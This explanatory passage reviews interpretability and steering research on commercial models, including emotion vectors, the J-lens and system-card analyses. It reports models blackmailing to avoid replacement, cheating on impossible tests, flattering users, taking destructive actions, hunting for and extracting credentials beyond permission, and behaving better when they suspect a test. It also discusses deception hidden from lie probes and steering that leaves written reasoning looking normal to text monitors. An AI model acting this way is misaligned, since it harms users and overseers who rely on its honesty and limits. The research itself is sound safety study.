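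A test with coin flips is harder to explain this way. The researchers wrote a user's message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin came up heads and one it dislikes if it came up tails, then had the model finish the *user's* sentence. In one example, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave each about 50%. So post-training had changed more than the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, or that the model itself has acquired preferences. They treat the result as evidence against the strict view that a finished assistant is still purely a predictor of text.

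They say they are unsure how complete their account is. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. They expect more post-training to create more opportunities for language models to develop goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a persona. But they did not find that the persona selection model became worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

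They also describe how a model could deceive people without simulating a deceptive character. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so a probe trained to recognise lying characters might detect nothing, even though the model as a whole was concealing what it had learned.

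## Interventions inside commercial frontier models

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their best models, so only they can change those models' activations. Most academic steering experiments therefore use open models. The developers have tried the same simple methods on the models they sell, and on records of those models doing real work.

### From one bridge to millions of features

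The best-known demonstration dates from May 2024. AIwire's *Anthropic Breaks Open the Black Box* (2024) describes how Anthropic applied dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders, to Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the millions of features represented the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the LessWrong post *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, features for other things in San Francisco and California lay close to it. When Anthropic held the bridge feature far above its normal range, Claude described itself as the bridge. For a day, the company let the public talk to a version that kept bringing up the bridge.

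Fixating a large commercial model on one topic shows that steering works there, but it is an easy form of control. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* gives an example with a subtler target, a feature related to gender bias. Without steering, the model's text used both "he" and "she". Steering at a strength of 5 turned the text into a discussion of gender in nursing, and a strength of 12 turned it into one about gender in education. This made the concept more prominent but the answer less relevant.

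### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories in which a character feels it, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations over these stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions from each emotion's average, much as in the basic steering recipe. Finally, they removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

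A vector built this way might respond only to emotional words. The researchers tested this with a cheerful message from a user who has taken Tylenol, feels great and wants more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams changes only one digit but makes the message alarming. The "terrified" vector was about equally active for both doses in the early layers, but clearly more active for the dangerous dose in the later layers.

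The vectors' main direction of variation runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and a second runs roughly from calm to intense ones. Positions along these directions correlated with human ratings of 45 of the emotions at 0.81 and 0.66, respectively. Joy and sadness pointed in partly opposite directions, whereas Park had found a mildly positive cosine between them in Gemma's word vectors. Subtracting the average of all emotions, which removes whatever joy and sadness share, may explain the difference. The two directions together account for only 41% of the variation among the emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the layout surprising and expect a simple model of word meanings to produce something similar.

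The vectors follow the emotion relevant to the current passage, not a lasting mood. Their activity at the last token before the assistant's reply predicted the reply's emotional tone better (correlation of 0.87) than their activity at the end of the user's message (0.59). The model uses a second, nearly perpendicular set of directions for the other speaker's emotions. Both sets work the same way when the speakers are "Person 1" and "Person 2" instead of a human and an assistant, so neither is specific to Claude's character.

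### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

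The researchers then steered the model by applying emotion vectors to the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 raises the chance of an activity being chosen from 50% to 77%. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly with the original correlation between the emotion and the scores (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's choices. But because the vector was applied to the activity's own words, it may have changed what the activity seemed to involve without changing how the model ranks activities.

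In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. In a separate coding evaluation, the model must write code that passes a set of tests, but no legitimate solution can pass them all. One task requires adding up a long list of numbers impossibly fast. The test lists happen to follow a pattern, so the model can cheat by using a short formula for the sum.

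The table shows how often the model used blackmail in one version of the scenario and how often it cheated on the list task. The steering strength was 0.05, meaning the added vector was a twentieth as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
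| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Each vector had opposite effects when steered in opposite directions, which general disruption can't easily explain. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was also more active on versions of the blackmail prompt that led to more blackmail. Together, these findings are stronger evidence that the model uses these representations than steering alone would be. Steering throughout the test is still unusual, because in ordinary text the vector's activity rises and falls from one passage to the next.

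Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect didn't depend only on whether the emotion was pleasant. Steering toward "angry" increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten with. Strong steering away from "calm" sometimes also led the model to expose the affair. The blackmail rate can therefore be low even when the model behaves just as badly.

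Text written under steering didn't always reveal the emotion. The model wrote in capitals and described its own plan as cheating when steered away from "calm". When steered toward "desperate", it cheated just as often on the list task, but its prose was composed and methodical, so someone monitoring only the text would have seen no sign of the emotion vector's influence.

Steering toward "calm" can also have unwanted effects. When a user held an implausible belief, steering toward "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. For example, when one user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but the model steered toward "loving" praised the user's gift.

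Sofroniew and colleagues also measured the vectors' activity in the base model and found a broadly similar pattern. Activity in the two models correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made the assistant more "brooding" and "reflective" and less "playful" and "spiteful", by similar amounts on both kinds of prompt. This fits the selection claim that emotions are available before post-training, which then adjusts their typical levels. However, the researchers used the same vectors for both models and assumed the vectors kept their meaning, so they couldn't have detected new emotion directions.

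### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. The J-lens starts from the model's vocabulary, whereas building emotion vectors requires choosing which emotions to look for.

Like the argument that steering vectors aren't unique, the method uses a Jacobian, here the matrix that relates a small change in an activation h to the resulting changes in the final activations at that token and every later one. Because the Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over the tokens of 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

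J = average of ∂h_final(later or same token) / ∂h(this token)

Multiplying the activation h by J and then by the model's output word vectors gives each word in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are the ones that h makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across contexts.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In a question about legs, an activation that represents a spider may make "8" more likely. Averaged over a thousand unrelated prompts, that effect should mostly vanish, while the tendency to make "spider" more likely remains. An older method, the logit lens, skips the matrix and reads a middle layer as if it were the final one. It agrees with the J-lens in the last few layers but works much worse in earlier ones.

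The J-lens gives every word a direction at every layer. The vocabulary has more words than the activation has dimensions, so combinations of these directions could reproduce any activation, and a space of all such combinations would be useless. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the *J-space* as the set of points that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce with positive weights. That limit is why the J-space accounts for so little of an activation. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) together reproduce the activation (3, 4) exactly. If only one direction is allowed, the best approximation is (0, 4), which captures 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length.

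In the real model, about 25 J-lens vectors at a typical token improved the reconstruction more than random directions. Together they explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explained. This measured figure would change with a different limit. Much of the remaining variance seems to concern grammar and other routine processing, judging by the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space.

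### Replacing a spider with an ant

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation:

h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V contains the two J-lens vectors, c is the amount of each in h, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (5, 1, 7) becomes (1, 5, 7). Swapping "spider" and "ant" in this way changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

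J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on the words a model writes, so adding "ant" would be expected to make the model write "ant". But an answer of 6 requires later layers to retrieve the number of legs an ant has. The "spider" vector might also have contained a little of "8", which would weaken this evidence. However, swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model represented the animal first and then used it to produce the answer.

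On 50 such questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A harder test used the same vector for several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the answers about the capital, language and continent. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times, rising to 101 when its strength was doubled. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common when the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space.

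The J-space part of a concept vector was small but affected the model's answers more than the rest of the vector did. Gurnee and colleagues computed vectors for the unspoken concepts by averaging activations, without the J-lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically contained 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the J-space amounts fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials. An ordinary steering vector may therefore consist mostly of components that have little to do with how the model reasons about the concept.

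A concept can be present in the J-space without the model using it for the current task. For a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. After "Spanish" was swapped with "French", the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

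Another experiment bears on whether steering can stop halfway between two concepts. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and gradually varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country, then switched abruptly to the other. This resembles the weekday result in *Spokes, not a Ring*, where the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. A vector halfway between two concepts can be constructed, but the model's layers tend to turn it into one or the other.

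Training can also put concepts into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour on uninterrupted tasks also improved, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space during those tasks, and removing them largely undid the improvement. The words were already in the model's vocabulary, so the training seems to have connected existing concepts to new situations.

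The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised misconduct might bypass the J-space, as fluent Spanish does.

### When a feature's label misleads

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's safety tests, uses emotion vectors, persona vectors and sparse autoencoder features to study the model's mistakes. Anthropic collected records of internal coding sessions in which an earlier version took a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't mentioned or overwriting a colleague's work. It cut off each record just before that action and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering.

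Steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Steering toward frustration or paranoia made them less common, as did persona vectors such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". In sessions without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active just before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think, so the pattern doesn't depend on artificially strong vectors.

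This seems to contradict the results for Sonnet 4.5, where "calm" prevented blackmail and cheating. The models differ, and so does what leads to the misconduct, so the word "calm" alone could not have predicted both effects. In the blackmail test, the model usually worked up to the threat in writing as pressure grew, and calm removed the pressure. In the coding sessions, the risk was that the model would run a command without deliberating first. Anthropic found that positive emotions reduced this deliberation, and suspects that they push the model to act at once.

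In one session, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. It searched the file system for them and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. Although a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search, strengthening it made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. Weakening it also reduced the search, because the model no longer considered the risky route and worked on the task by ordinary means.

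Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness. An invented example shows how this can make the effect rise and then fall:

| Strength of the risk feature | Considers the action | Refuses after considering it | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Medium | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| High | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |

Starting from the middle row, either strengthening or weakening the feature makes the action less common, as in the credentials session. Starting from the bottom row, weakening the feature makes the action about ten times as common, because it removes the refusals faster than it removes the idea. Starting from the top row, moderate strengthening has a similar effect, and Anthropic saw misconduct rise and then fall in some other settings. Anthropic also notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all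 negative and intense. This supports the explanation only weakly, since even the closest vector has a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature.

The feature's label was accurate, since the feature was active on unsafe code. But as with the dictionary features in the Gemma models, what a feature responds to can be a poor guide to the effect of strengthening it. Anthropic found that individual features often had different causal effects before and after parts of post-training, which made it hard to trace changes in behaviour to particular features. It had more success searching the training data for examples in which similar actions had been rewarded.

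### Removing a reason for caution

A model may avoid an action because it represents the action as dangerous, wrong or likely to be a trap. An intervention that removes this representation also removes a reason to avoid the action, even if nothing has made the action more attractive. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the steered model expressed fewer moral doubts about it.

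The clearest example involves a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 through six versions of the blackmail scenario, 30 times each. The model never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of runs it wrote that the situation was a test. They then removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". After this change, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion was one of several reasons for its good behaviour.

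The 7% is an imperfect estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in a real company, because the concepts removed by the intervention can also be useful outside tests. When Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated results planted to mislead it, "fake", "fraud" and "injection" dominated its J-lens readout. A model without the concept of fakery may treat a test as real, but it may also be worse at recognising a real deception.

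Anthropic did a similar experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, using difference-of-averages vectors for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing them moderately increased misconduct in simulated conversations, mainly by making the model more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Suppressing vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving, had smaller or no significant effects.

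Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model represents its reckless actions as transgressions while it carries them out, and that steering against its representations of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, published in September, again includes an analysis of the model's internals.

### What outsiders can check

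The developers' studies cover models and tasks that academic researchers can't access. The destructive commands in the Mythos sessions arose during employees' real programming work, not in scenarios invented to provoke them. The emotion and J-space results show that interventions based on simple averages and swaps still work in models far more capable than Llama 2 or Gemma 2.

The same companies, however, choose the models, the scenarios and the features to report. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their blackmail experiments on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. The Mythos analyses also used earlier versions, some with more pronounced problems than the released model. Figures such as 22% and 72% therefore show that an emotion vector can strongly affect behaviour, but they are not estimates of how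 often customers would encounter that behaviour. OpenAI's experiments with the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o are just as difficult for outsiders to repeat.

Outsiders can test the methods on open models. The website Neuronpedia publishes J-lens readouts for some of them, and anyone with an open model could rebuild the emotion vectors from generated stories. One test of the 2024 feature work used open-source sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1. It reproduced basic feature extraction and steering, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.
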